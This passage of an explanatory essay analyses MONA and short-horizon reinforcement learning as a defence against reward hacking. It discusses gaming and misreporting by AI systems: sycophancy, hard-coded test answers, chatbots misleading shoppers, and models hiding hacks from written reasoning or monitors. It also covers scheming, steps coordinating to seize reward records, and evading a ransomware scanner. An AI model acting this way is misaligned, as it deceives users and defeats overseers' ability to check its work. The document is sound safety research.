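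The same reasoning applies within an episode when the horizon is one step, because what happens in the next room then doesn't reinforce the robot's action, much as what happens in the next episode doesn't in ordinary RL. If a robot starts out caring about the whole afternoon and oils its lens, it gets a 6 instead of a 7, and training weakens whatever led it to do so. If the owner gives both actions a 7, training doesn't weaken the robot's concern for the whole afternoon, so that concern can remain. It can also remain if the robot understands that it is in training and leaves the lens alone for now.

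The network that unlearned its hack in the camera grid was small and had no evident way to detect that it was in training, so the result is little evidence about a model that hides its aims.

### Cooperation between steps

A model that wants credit only for its current action might seem unable to carry out a long plan. Redwood Research makes a version of this argument, noting that it would be nearly impossible to seize power in a single action. A longer plan would require the model to accept a lower score now so that its later steps could benefit, and it couldn't force those steps to give anything in return.

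Later steps could, however, reward earlier ones for their help. Suppose that early actions help the model gain control of the system that records its rewards. At the step where it gains control, the model has no selfish reason to raise the rewards recorded for earlier steps, but doing so would take almost no effort. A slight concern for its other steps, or a general habit of making bargains that take little effort to keep, could be enough. But the model might also hold back at each step and leave the risk of being caught to the others. Redwood Research concludes that cooperation would be complicated but quite plausible, and is not much reassured by the difficulty.

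This matters for one of its suggestions about MONA. Once training has produced a model that cares only about the credit for its current action, developers could set the approval to zero or near zero for real tasks and tell the model that its only reward will come at the end. The model would then have a reason to work towards the final result at every step, and could perform as well as one that seeks reward for the whole episode. But developers would lose the overseer's check on each step, and would rely on the model's narrow motives to stop it from coordinating its steps towards something harmful.

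Those motives may also change during use. Redwood Research argues that if a mostly short-sighted model also has a weak long-term goal, that goal may win out when the model reflects on what it wants, because wanting reward now gives it little reason to preserve that desire for later. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes reflection's effect as the most important omission from the original behavioral selection model, and possibly the dominant cause of an AI system's motives. It also says that ideas passed between copies of an AI could change its motives, much as culture has shaped human ones. Limiting credit during training does not prevent these later changes.

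### Choosing models by their results

Developers usually train several models, compare them, keep the best and adjust the settings for the next attempt. If they compare the models by their results over whole episodes, they can reintroduce the long horizon that they excluded from training.

For example, suppose a company trains twenty cleaning robots with a one-step horizon, then copies those with the highest total reward over an afternoon. One robot still oils its lens by habit and skips the dusting. It scores 42, while the robots without this habit score 35. One-step training was slowly discouraging the habit, but copying this robot spreads it, even if nobody at the company recognises the hack or wants it.

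Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this effect directly. Their main test for reinforcement learning was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action, which it can't observe. The rewards are as follows.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last time** | −0.5 | −1 |
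| **Cooperated last time** | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. An agent that always defects gets −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. Cooperation represents a set-up step because its only benefit is a higher reward later. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so a properly short-sighted agent should defect, and the test counts cooperation as a failure.

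Agents trained with a standard policy-gradient algorithm almost always passed. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, randomly varying their settings, such as how fast they learn. The rewards were the same, and each learner still had a discount factor of zero. With large populations, the agents now often failed by learning to cooperate. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent selection.

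Selection over a longer period explains part of this, because a population that cooperates collects more reward. But the effect appeared even when selection happened after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so its current reward tends to be high and selection favours it. To test this explanation, they ran Q-learning with a discount factor of zero and no outer loop. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time.

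Q-learning failed because the agent tended to repeat itself. It mostly defected just after defecting, which earns −0.5, and mostly cooperated just after cooperating, which earns 0. Its estimates therefore mixed up the effect of the current action with that of the previous one. So a discount factor of zero is not always enough to make even the training short-sighted. The problem is less likely when the agent can see the situation its earlier actions have produced, as in the MONA experiments.

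Another experiment used a simple simulation of a news recommender. The recommender had to predict which articles users would click on, but its recommendations also changed users' interests and how often they returned. Over 20 trials, adding population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner. It also made users' interests change faster and further, though the extra change appeared only among recommenders above 60% accuracy. More capable systems seem better at exploiting the incentive that selection reveals.

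Their remedy, *context swapping*, moves the learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefits the next learner to arrive. This reduced cooperation to nearly its original level in most versions of the prisoner's dilemma, although cooperation still reached 20% in one version with a small population. Context swapping did not work in the news simulation.

These systems were very simple. The policy in the prisoner's dilemma had a single adjustable number, and population-based training copies the learners' parameters directly, which gives it more control over them than most tuning methods have. A developer who picks the best of three runs applies far weaker selection than the experiment did, though an automated search over hundreds of runs comes closer. Developers who use a short horizon could reduce the risk by comparing runs on step-by-step approval, but then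 they couldn't use outcome measures to check whether the product works.

Developers also select models by how safe they appear. Redwood Research warns that rejecting every model with visible faults can favour models that hide their faults because they want above all to be kept. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* similarly argues that a model with longer-term aims has a reason to pass the developers' tests, while one that cares only about the current episode has no reason to worry about being rejected later. Selection between models can therefore work against the short-sighted motives that one-step training favours.

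### How far do the rewards reach?

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, argues that the larger problem is what information the reward is based on. By "behaviorist" he means a reward that depends only on visible actions and the state of the world. With such a reward, punishing a lie is indistinguishable from punishing getting caught in a lie. Since no overseer catches everything, training reinforces "follow the rules" inconsistently but reinforces "follow the rules unless you can get away with breaking them" consistently. Byrnes expects sufficiently powerful reinforcement learning to produce the second motive and that motive to generalise to much worse behaviour.

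MONA's approval is usually of this kind, since the overseer judges what the agent does and not why. If the agent sometimes gains approval within a single step by breaking a rule without being noticed, it could learn Byrnes's lesson at any horizon.

Byrnes rejects MONA mainly because he thinks it would limit what an AI system can do. His secondary worry is that training meant to produce only short-term desires might accidentally produce long-term ones too. Shah replied that rewards always cover actions within some limited period, and that training should make secretive power-seeking attractive only if it increases reward within that period. He expects the period to be fairly short even in ordinary RL, and also wants to use MONA.

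Byrnes answered that in the systems he has in mind, which would learn and plan somewhat like the human brain, the length of a plan is not limited by the period that rewards have covered. He gave the example of his ten-year-old child, who has a 30-year career plan. The example shows that a learner can form goals that extend far beyond the period of its past rewards, but not that a language model will do so under one-step training. Byrnes agreed with Shah that this concern was about what might go wrong, not what definitely would, and toned down the passage.

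He also thinks current language model training already resembles MONA in some ways, which limits long-term power-seeking but doesn't necessarily eliminate it. Developers may give up this protection as they look for more capable systems. Another commenter expected the period covered by rewards to grow to a year or more, because many valuable tasks can't easily be divided into short pieces.

*Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, an earlier post by Byrnes, describes a related proposal that includes myopic training as a modest attempt to avoid accidentally rewarding directly dangerous behaviour, not as a complete solution to safety. The evidence supports a similarly modest claim. One-step training stops later rewards from reinforcing a set-up step, but it does not determine the model's goals. An agent that already wants to oil the lens for its own reasons may do so once the owner's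 marks no longer matter to it.

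## What about hacks that fit inside a single step?

Even a short-sighted agent with no hidden aims has a reason to make its current action look good. One-step training and ordinary RL differ only in how they treat later rewards. Both count an action's own reward in full, so if a bad action earns a high reward immediately, shortening the horizon doesn't remove the incentive to take it.

### Flattery and hard-coded answers

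Sycophancy is the usual example. Suppose a user shows a chatbot a business plan with a serious flaw, and would rate honest criticism a 6 and warm praise a 9. A single reply can earn the 9 immediately, so one-step training teaches the chatbot to praise the plan, just as ordinary RL would. Splitting the reply into shorter steps wouldn't help much, because the user would probably enjoy each flattering sentence too.

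Farquhar and colleagues saw another single-step hack in their coding environment, at the step where the agent writes the program. Some programs compared the input with each test's input and returned the answer that the test expected. Such a program passes every test, however thorough the tests are, and solves nothing else. Lindner told Filan that MONA isn't supposed to fix this hack, but that it happened more often with ordinary RL than with MONA. He didn't say why.

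The researchers countered the hack with a length penalty of 0.002 per character, because writing a separate case for every test makes a program long. The lengths and pass rates below are invented.

| | Tests passed | Length | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded answers | 10 of 10 | 400 characters | 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 |
| Honest program that works | 10 of 10 | 150 characters | 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7 |
| Honest program with mistakes | 4 of 10 | 150 characters | 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 |

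With these lengths, the penalty favours honest programs only if they pass more than half of the tests. On problems the agent can't solve, hard-coding still earns more reward than an honest attempt.

The penalty probably also made the multi-step hack more attractive to ordinary RL. In the sorting problem, returning the list unchanged instead of sorting it saves eight characters, which reduces the penalty by 0.016.

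The length penalty is a patch that the researchers could choose because they knew what the hard-coded programs looked like and why they were bad. The overseer therefore still needs to be able to detect single-step hacks.

### Are single-step hacks the lesser problem?

Farquhar and colleagues still consider it progress if only single-step hacks remain. They assume that single actions are easier to evaluate than long courses of action, and that single-step hacks are typically less dangerous.

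Lindner defended the first assumption to Filan by arguing that an agent has far more ways to trick an overseer in ten steps than in one step of the same size. This comparison is convincing, but it doesn't show that any particular step is easy to judge. A single step might produce a program of several thousand lines with one subtle weakness that only a specialist would find.

The assumption is weakest when the action directly influences the overseer's judgement. Flattery can do this in one sentence, and Filan remarked that an AI system might not need long to corrupt its oversight this way.

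Designers can limit the harm from a single-step hack by making each step short enough that its effect is small, whereas a multi-step plan can combine the effects of many steps. Rewarding outcomes over long periods also encourages the agent to gather resources and avoid shutdown. Farquhar and colleagues consider this a particularly dangerous kind of reward hacking. They expect single-step hacks to more often produce something useless rather than harmful, and the hard-coded programs are an example.

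However, some single actions do lasting damage. An agent with access to a company's systems could delete the only backup or publish a customer database with one command. A low score afterwards discourages the agent from doing it again but doesn't undo the damage. Small harms also add up. Flattering one user may do little damage, but a chatbot that has learned to flatter will do it in every conversation where flattery works.

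Farquhar and colleagues also raise the possibility that an agent could reason about its own goals and take one action that commits its later selves to them. For instance, it might start a program that keeps pursuing a goal after the current step. One-step training gives the agent no incentive to do this, but it doesn't stop an agent that already aims to.

Moving the boundary between steps can also turn a multi-step hack into a single-step one. In the MONA paper, Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to make money by emailing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. A scanner catches the ransomware in outgoing code, but ordinary RL might then teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Farquhar and colleagues argue that MONA would not teach this, because compression doesn't make the action look more useful to the overseer. Their argument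 holds if compressing and sending are separate steps. If one step covers both, and the scanner's alarm lowers that step's reward, then compression raises the reward immediately and one-step training can teach it too.

### How long should a step be?

When each room is a separate step, one-step training discourages the cleaning robot from oiling the lens. But if the owner treats the whole afternoon as one step and scores it with a single total, oiling the lens and skipping the dust earns 42, compared with 35 for honest work. The robot then learns the hack even with one-step training, because the entire plan fits inside the step.

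Farquhar and colleagues say a step should be no longer than the overseer can evaluate accurately, and safely shorter than any step in which the agent could do unacceptable harm. Within these limits, a longer step is better because it gives the agent more freedom to find good solutions. Shorter steps also reduce capability and require more supervision time. Lindner's version of the rule also excludes steps in which the agent could set up a plan that people can't recover from.

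Most environments have a natural unit for a step, such as one reply in a conversation or one request to a website, and designers can combine or divide these units. A weak agent can safely take long steps, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that the safe length for a strongly superhuman agent may be very short, and that nobody knows how short.

Lindner suggested that designers first work out what harm a model could do on a given timescale, then test how well the overseer judges steps of different lengths. Arguments might establish that steps up to some length are safe, and experiments might support somewhat longer steps. One experiment would plant known faults in the agent's work and count how many the overseer catches. This would still overestimate how well the overseer catches faults that nobody had thought to plant.

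Some actions do harm in a single step, however short the optimization horizon is. Deleting the only backup is an example, even though the overseer may easily see that it is wrong. In such cases, the agent should need permission before it acts, or should train in a copy of the system where nothing real can be lost.

### Agents that work for hours

Developers increasingly want agents to finish long jobs alone. Lindner suggested letting an agent work for about an hour and then evaluating whether it has a good approach, instead of letting it work for a day and evaluating the final result. How much an agent can do between reviews depends on its abilities, and METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of these. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with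 a 50% success rate.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. This is at the upper edge of what the benchmark covers, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the current tasks.

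The 16 hours are hours of human work. METR explains that the horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long an agent can run alone, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. If an agent is four times faster, it finishes a 16-hour task in four hours, and an overseer who checks once an hour has to judge four hours' worth of skilled human work as a single step. If the overseer sees only the finished job, the whole job is one step, and a one-step horizon doesn't rule out any hack within it.

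The figures are also very uncertain. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The horizon is also much shorter when the required success rate is higher. For Claude Opus 4.5, it fell from 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success to 27 minutes at 80% (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*).

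METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google point to far shorter horizons for real work than the benchmark suggests.

These caveats matter less for safety than for forecasts of how useful agents will be. An unreliable agent can still do harm, so a designer should also consider what it could manage in one attempt out of ten, which would include longer tasks than its 50% horizon. Messy work is also harder to oversee because, as Lee points out, people may disagree even about whether finished real work was done well. An agent may be able to do less on such work, but the overseer may also have to judge it in shorter steps.

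METR's figures describe only the agent. To choose a step length, a developer would also need a matching figure for the overseer, such as the length of work at which it starts to miss one serious fault in ten. METR's checks give some idea of the effort involved. After an evaluation of about 1,000 runs, METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual review to flag possible reward hacks, and several people then examine the flagged runs.

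### Judging an answer by its consequences

A different remedy for single-step hacks is to let the overseer see what an answer leads to. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this *hindsight simulation* in *RLHS*. They argue that people rate a chatbot inaccurately because they have to predict whether its advice will turn out well, and the chatbot can influence that prediction.

The main test used a chatbot that advises shoppers. A customer needs a certain feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and chooses among three products or buys nothing. The chatbot can see every product's features, but the customer has to ask about them. The customer's true utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the feature. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

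The researchers trained chatbots on ratings from simulated customers, given right after the conversation. Satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, when none did. With hindsight simulation, a language model simulated the purchase and showed the rater whether the product met the requirement before the rater scored the conversation. Chatbots trained on these later ratings told the truth about the televisions, and their true utility rose above zero.

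The researchers then tried both kinds of chatbot on 200 people. Participants gave a rating from 1 to 5 before learning how their purchase had turned out and another afterwards.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

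People who hadn't seen the outcome rated the misleading chatbot about as highly as the honest one, even though a short conversation with it left customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. This is a counterexample to the hope that single-step hacks will be easy to notice and mostly useless.

The effect on sycophancy was much smaller. On a sycophancy test from the TrustLLM benchmark, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685. Training on immediate ratings raised this to 0.700, and hindsight simulation lowered it to 0.667. Training covered only shopping, so any improvement had to carry over from there. The average score for avoiding made-up claims improved more, from 0.43 with immediate ratings to 0.50 with hindsight simulation.

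Liang and colleagues explain the benefit by comparing two quantities. Let s be the true state of the world, for example whether the television has 8K resolution, and let z be the customer's state of mind after the conversation. U(s, z) is the utility that the customer can then expect, given how someone in that state of mind will act. The two kinds of rating correspond to

foresight value = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from what the customer believes,

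hindsight value = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from the simulator's model of the world.

A false claim about the resolution can raise the foresight value by changing what the customer believes, but it can't raise the hindsight value this way as long as the simulator doesn't take its facts from the conversation. Liang and colleagues add that this works even if the simulator is somewhat inaccurate, because the chatbot can't influence the simulator's errors.

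However, z remains in both formulas, so the chatbot still gains by influencing what the customer does next. In the shop this is harmless, because the outcome measure is sound and the chatbot can raise it only by steering people towards suitable products. In the loan experiment with the frozen model, the outcome measure favoured Welsh applicants, so the agent learned to steer the frozen model through the tone of its summaries. Hindsight therefore helps when people predict badly but can recognise a good outcome, and does harm when they can mistake a bad outcome for a good one.

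Farquhar and colleagues would rather handle single-step hacks in future superhuman systems through scalable oversight. Their loan result supports the warning about outcomes, but they don't show that scalable oversight would have caught the misleading sales advice. Liang and colleagues tested consequences that follow from one decision. They acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture longer processes with many stages, where multi-step hacks would arise.

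### Rewarding the written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they act, so a developer could treat each part of that reasoning as a step and reward it. A commenter on Farquhar and colleagues' post described how this might work. A human rater sees a problem, its intended solution, the reasoning so far and two possible next steps, and chooses the better step. Raters would prefer several small steps that each made sense to a leap they couldn't follow, even if the leap was correct. The commenter argued that an AI system could more easily fool a person about the result of a task that takes weeks than about a single step.

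But the rater sees only the text, which may not reflect how the model reaches its decision. Suppose a model gets a 2 when it writes that it will hard-code the expected answers and an 8 when it writes a respectable plan, but hard-codes the answers in both cases. One-step training will reinforce the respectable plan. The grader may catch the program at the next step, but if it doesn't, the model has learned to omit the hack from its written reasoning and still carry it out.

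Rewarding only the final answer has a different drawback, because misleading reasoning can then itself become a multi-step hack. Lindner told Filan that also rewarding good-looking reasoning might hide the misleading reasoning without stopping it. Farquhar and colleagues conclude from the loan experiment that developers who train with a reward from a monitor should avoid full-horizon RL unless they will tolerate encoded reasoning.

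A one-step horizon removes the incentive to hide information for later steps, but not the incentive to make the current reasoning look good. The second incentive could destroy useful evidence, such as the reasoning in the Hugging Face attack, where investigators could recognise the cheating partly because the agents often described it openly. OpenAI's plan to use more graders that assess how an agent did its work carries this risk if those graders read the reasoning as well as the record of actions.

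Developers can reduce the pressure by hiding the reasoning from the graders and showing it only to monitors whose findings don't affect the reward. The overseer then has to judge actions without seeing the reasoning, though it can still ask for a separate explanation. Training also still shapes the reasoning indirectly. If the reasoning and the action belong to one step, approval of the action reinforces both, so a model may still learn to think about how to please its overseer. But it has no direct incentive to hide such thoughts, so a monitor is more likely to find them.

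## How much capability does a short horizon give up?

In theory, an agent that relies on its overseer for foresight need not lose any capability, and it can even outperform the expert whose judgement trained it. In practice, the loss depends on how much better overseers are at judging actions than at thinking of them, and nobody seems to have measured that loss on realistic tasks.

### Two theorems

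Farquhar and colleagues prove two results about what one-step training can achieve. Both concern the return from the original reward, before anyone adds approval. For a policy π, let V(s) be the return that π can expect from situation s onwards. The overseer's approval of an action is γE[V(s′)], where s′ is the situation that the action leads to. The one-step agent therefore maximizes

r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)],

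which is the expected return from taking action a now and leaving everything afterwards to π.

Theorem C.3 shows that one-step training finds an optimal policy if π is itself optimal. A policy is optimal if, in every situation, it picks an action with the highest sum of immediate reward and best possible later return, and the one-step agent maximizes this sum when π is optimal. However, an overseer who could supply approval based on an optimal π would already know how to do the task perfectly.

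Theorem C.4 is more useful because π can be any expert, however far from optimal. From any starting situation, the one-step agent's expected return is at least as high as the expert's. To see why, suppose the agent chooses one action and then hands control to the expert. The expert's own choice was among the agent's options, so the agent's choice can't lower the expected return. By the same argument, letting the agent also make the second choice can't lower it, and so on until the agent has made every choice in the episode.

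### Improving on the owner

Suppose the cleaning robot cleans a room in two steps. It fetches a tool, which earns no marks, and then uses it. The owner always uses a broom. With a vacuum cleaner, the owner would clean only the open floor, and they do not know how to use the steam cleaner. The marks are invented, and there is no discounting.

| Tool | Mark if the owner finishes the room | Highest possible mark |
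|---|---|---|
| Broom | 5 | 5 |
| Vacuum cleaner | 6 | 8 |
| Steam cleaner | 2 | 10 |

A robot that imitates the owner fetches the broom and earns 5. If approval equals the mark in the middle column, one-step training teaches the robot to fetch the vacuum cleaner instead. At the second step only the mark for the room counts, and the robot discovers by trial and error that vacuuming under the furniture earns 8, more than the owner would have earned with any of the tools.

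Ordinary RL finds the steam cleaner and earns 10. The one-step robot misses it because fetching the steam cleaner helps only if the robot then uses it in a way the owner wouldn't. A two-step horizon would be enough to find it, and so would one-step training with the last column as approval.

The overseer could also train in rounds, replacing the owner's marks with those the trained robot would earn. In the second round, approval for the steam cleaner would rise from 2 to 10, because the robot has learned how to use it. Repeated rounds can eventually reach the optimal policy, but they also make the approval depend on the results of the agent's later behaviour again, which restores the incentive for multi-step hacks.

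The guarantee in Theorem C.4 depends on accurate approval. If the owner rates a feather duster 7 when nobody can earn more than 4 with it, the robot will fetch the duster and do worse than an imitator. Approval from a learned model may be much less accurate, as the low task success in Heath's pilot suggests.

### Measured reward and real quality

Farquhar and colleagues describe imitation as a "0-step" improvement on the expert and MONA as a "1-step" improvement. Ordinary RL optimizes over the whole episode and isn't tied to an expert. Measured reward therefore usually rises from imitation to MONA to ordinary RL.

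The designer may rank these options differently. Suppose the steam cleaner earns its 10 only because steam fogs the robot's camera, but the room deserves a 3.

| Method | Measured mark | Real quality if steam cleans well | Real quality if steam fogs the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| MONA | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Ordinary RL | 10 | 10 | 3 |

The owner sees only the measured marks. The result is 2 points worse with MONA than with ordinary RL if the steam cleaner works, and 5 points better if it only fogs the camera, so MONA is the better choice if the chance of fogging is above two in seven. Real developers don't know this probability or the size of either effect. Farquhar and colleagues similarly say that the right choice depends on how much novel strategies could help or harm, and on how likely training is to find helpful or harmful ones.

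In the MONA paper's experiments, MONA earned less measured reward but did better on the held-out tests. However, those tasks were designed so that hacking would increase the reward. When the reward accurately measures performance, the reward that MONA gives up is a real loss of performance.

### Move 37

Farquhar and colleagues use AlphaGo's Move 37 as an example of the capability a short horizon can sacrifice. They write that such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA, because the move's foresight surprised humans. An overseer who sees no merit in a move won't approve of it, even if it would lead to a win.

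Filan, who follows computer Go closely, doubted that this move was beyond human judgement. Lee Sedol thought hard about it instead of dismissing it. Commentators found it unusual but seemed to understand the idea once they saw it. Filan thought a 5-dan amateur, a strong player but well below professional level, would not have rated the move highly, but a top professional of the time might have. He added that people who took the move seriously still didn't see why it was the best one.

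Approval has to rank actions. If an expert finds an unconventional move interesting but rates a conventional one slightly higher, one-step training favours the conventional move. Longer evaluation may change the ranking, and Lindner suggested that a team of experts could debate a move at length before rating it.

Filan thought some of the opening moves that Go programs introduced were better examples. They looked wrong to people until someone played out the next ten or so moves and found that the obvious replies failed. A typical game lasts about 200 moves, so an overseer who could look ten moves ahead might recover much of what they would miss by looking only one move ahead.

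He proposed an experiment to measure this. Researchers would take a Go program about as strong as a 5-dan amateur and use its value function, which estimates how good each position is, as the approval for a new agent. They would then measure how much stronger the agent became than the original program. If the approval is exact, Theorem C.4 implies that the agent will be at least as good as the program, but doesn't determine how much better.

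Lindner liked the proposal. He thought one-step training with a good approval signal might produce significantly superhuman play, though it would still miss some exceptional moves. Both thought a graduate student could plausibly run the experiment, despite the computation involved. The amount needed has fallen a great deal since AlphaGo. Eric Jang, who has worked on neural networks for robotics, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that in 2020 the open-source project KataGo cut the computation needed to train a very strong Go program from scratch by a factor of 40.

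No one appears to have published an attempt at the experiment. It would measure only the capability lost by using a short horizon, since Go has no faulty reward to protect against.

### Judging and inventing

Lindner is optimistic because he thinks people can judge ideas better than they can invent them. He told Filan that he often recognises a student's research proposal as excellent even though he would never have thought of it himself. An agent trained on such judgements could therefore become a much better researcher than he is, and approval from better researchers could improve it further. He hoped it would be good enough to provide much of the benefit of a superhuman system, for example by automating alignment research, but he didn't claim that it would match the best that outcome-based training could achieve.

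The size of this advantage varies by task. A commenter on Farquhar and colleagues' post argued that MONA might match the best models from ordinary RL on tasks where good ideas are obvious once proposed. The commenter thought the agent would contribute nothing where judging an idea is harder than having it, because the overseer would in effect be working alone. Many early steps in a long project may be closer to this second case, since their value depends on later work.

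Another reader asked whether an AI overseer could choose the actions equally well itself, which would make it unnecessary to train an agent on its approval. Shah replied that the agent's true performance rose during training in both language environments, so it became better than the model it started from. In the loan task, the overseer was a copy of that starting model. This supports the idea that approval can teach an agent to do more than its overseer could do unaided, but Shah noted that part of the feedback came from elsewhere, such as whether the loan decision was correct. The researchers did not report a direct comparison with an overseer that chose every action.

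### When looking less far ahead works better

A short horizon can improve performance even when the reward is perfect, because a learner may predict the distant future poorly. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studied a planner that estimates from limited data how its actions change the situation, then finds the best policy for this estimated model. With little data, a planner that looks far ahead will often pick a policy that exploits errors in the model. This is *overfitting*, as when a statistical model fits the noise in its data.

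They show that a longer horizon makes overfitting easier because more policies can be optimal. They control the horizon with the discount factor γ and keep the rewards fixed. At γ = 0, only one policy can be optimal whatever the model predicts, provided no situation has two actions tied for the highest immediate reward. The number of possible optimal policies never falls as γ rises, and under a mild condition it eventually reaches at least |A|^(|S|−2), where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of situations. With 2 actions and 10 situations, it rises from 1 to at least 256 of the 1,024 policies.

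They also prove a bound on how much return the planner can lose compared with the best policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is no more than

R(γₑ − γ) / ((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + (2R / (1 − γ)²) × √(log(2|S||A|N / δ) / 2n).

Here γₑ is the discount factor the designers use to judge the result, γ is the one used for planning, R is the largest possible reward, N is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ, and n is the number of times each action was observed in each situation. The first term is the loss from ignoring later rewards, and it disappears as γ approaches γₑ. The second is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model. It increases with γ and shrinks with more data, so the bound is usually lowest at an intermediate horizon, which lengthens as the planner gets more data.

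Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern in 1,000 randomly generated environments with 10 situations and 2 actions. In the random environments of *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the bound was lowest at γ = 0 when there were fewer than 50,000 samples and at the full discount factor when there were more than 900,000.

Reducing overfitting is a different benefit from preventing reward hacks. Farquhar and colleagues point out that overfitting is a failure to generalise from the training data, while reward hacking can occur even if the agent generalises perfectly. More data makes long-range predictions more accurate, which weakens the statistical case for a short horizon. But if the reward is faulty, accurate predictions also help the agent find the fault. A developer who shortens the horizon only to improve performance would have reason to lengthen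 it as the training data grows, when undetected hacks may become more of a concern.

### How developers assign credit now

Recent training of language-model agents mostly uses long horizons. A common algorithm, GRPO, runs the agent several times on the same task and compares the final rewards. *Self-Credit* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which each run gets a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure, and every *token* (a word or part of a word) that the agent wrote in that run gets the same credit. If two of eight runs succeed, the average reward is 0.25. Before any rescaling, a token's credit is its run's reward minus this average, which is 0.75 in the successful runs and −0.25 in the failed runs. A set-up step in a successful run gets the full 0.75, regardless of whether the overseer would have approved of it.

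Giving every action in a run the same reward is crude for long tasks. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports that agent runs now span from 10 to more than 100 turns, and that runs in one software-engineering set-up averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. A mistake in the third turn can lead to dozens of sensible later actions being penalized equally. Researchers have responded with many finer methods, and Zhang's survey covers 69 papers published between January 2024 and July 2026.

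Most of these methods still use the final result. For example, *TRACE* (2026) splits a run at each tool call and gives each part its own credit, but still derives that credit from the checked outcome. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes MT-GRPO, which gives an early turn credit for its own quality, such as how useful a search was, plus a share of the final outcome.

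Giving a separate reward for each turn doesn't by itself create a short horizon. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) places a reward at the end of every turn but trains with an estimator that adds later rewards to the immediate one. To use MONA, a developer would have to stop this sum at the end of each turn. Setting the discount factor to zero would make the horizon too short, because the estimator treats each token as a step. Only the last token of a turn would then get credit for that turn's reward.

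The term "process supervision" can obscure this difference. Lindner told Filan that some people once used it to mean almost exactly what MONA does. It now typically means rewarding individual steps while still optimizing the sum of those rewards.

Better credit assignment may even strengthen the incentive for multi-step hacks. If every token gets the same credit, training reinforces a hack's set-up step no more than the irrelevant actions around it. A method that correctly identifies that step as the cause of a later success will reinforce it more than those actions.

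The performance gains of these methods over whole-episode credit are hard to summarise because the studies use different tasks, models and budgets. Zhang avoids ranking results across papers. There appears to be no published comparison of any of these methods with a true one-step horizon on a modern language-model agent, so how much capability MONA gives up in current training is unknown.

### Why companies might not use it

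A reader of the MONA researchers' post asked why companies weren't already using the method if it worked, since it seemed an easily scalable way to train computer-using agents. Shah, who works at Google DeepMind, declined to speculate publicly about companies' reasons. But he thought every AI lab was inefficient enough that he could suggest improvements, even to one that cared only about capability. So the fact that companies don't use a method is only weak evidence that it doesn't work.

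He also gave a more specific reason. MONA often lowers the reward that developers measure, and in early 2025 there was little serious reward hacking to justify this loss, so developers probably wouldn't want it. The MONA paper likewise advises against using the method on the systems of that time, describing them as too weak, and the stakes of their use as too low, to need it. It makes an exception for a developer who can't accept even rare disguised violations of some safety property and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. It also predicts that the case for MONA will grow as agents' tasks become more complex and success becomes harder to define.

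The method is closer to existing practice than this suggests. Lindner remarked that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training chatbots on people's ratings, "is kind of MONA already", because developers typically optimize each response by itself. A chatbot trained this way is not rewarded for steering a conversation towards an easier question three turns later. Developers become tempted to lengthen the horizon when they move from chatbots to agents that work for hours.

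Training with a short horizon also requires more supervision. One-step training saves some computation, but Lindner thought the approval feedback would probably use more resources than this saves. One-step training may also need less data, because an agent that learns good first steps early spends more of its training in promising situations. He thought MONA could plausibly improve performance in the near term, but said nobody had settled how efficient it is.

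Companies have the least incentive to use MONA against the hacks it is meant to prevent. If a company uses its best evaluation as the reward, an agent trained with ordinary RL will usually score higher on that evaluation, whether it works well or hacks. Farquhar and colleagues note that a high-quality test kept out of training might reveal the difference. Without one, the company in the cleaning example sees scores of 8 and 10, and has to choose the 8 because of a fault it has never observed. Farquhar hopes that a coalition could form behind designs that are good enough rather than as powerful as possible, provided people believe they can still get the benefits they want from AI, but he calls this a gamble.

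## Can debate help an overseer that cannot find the hack alone?

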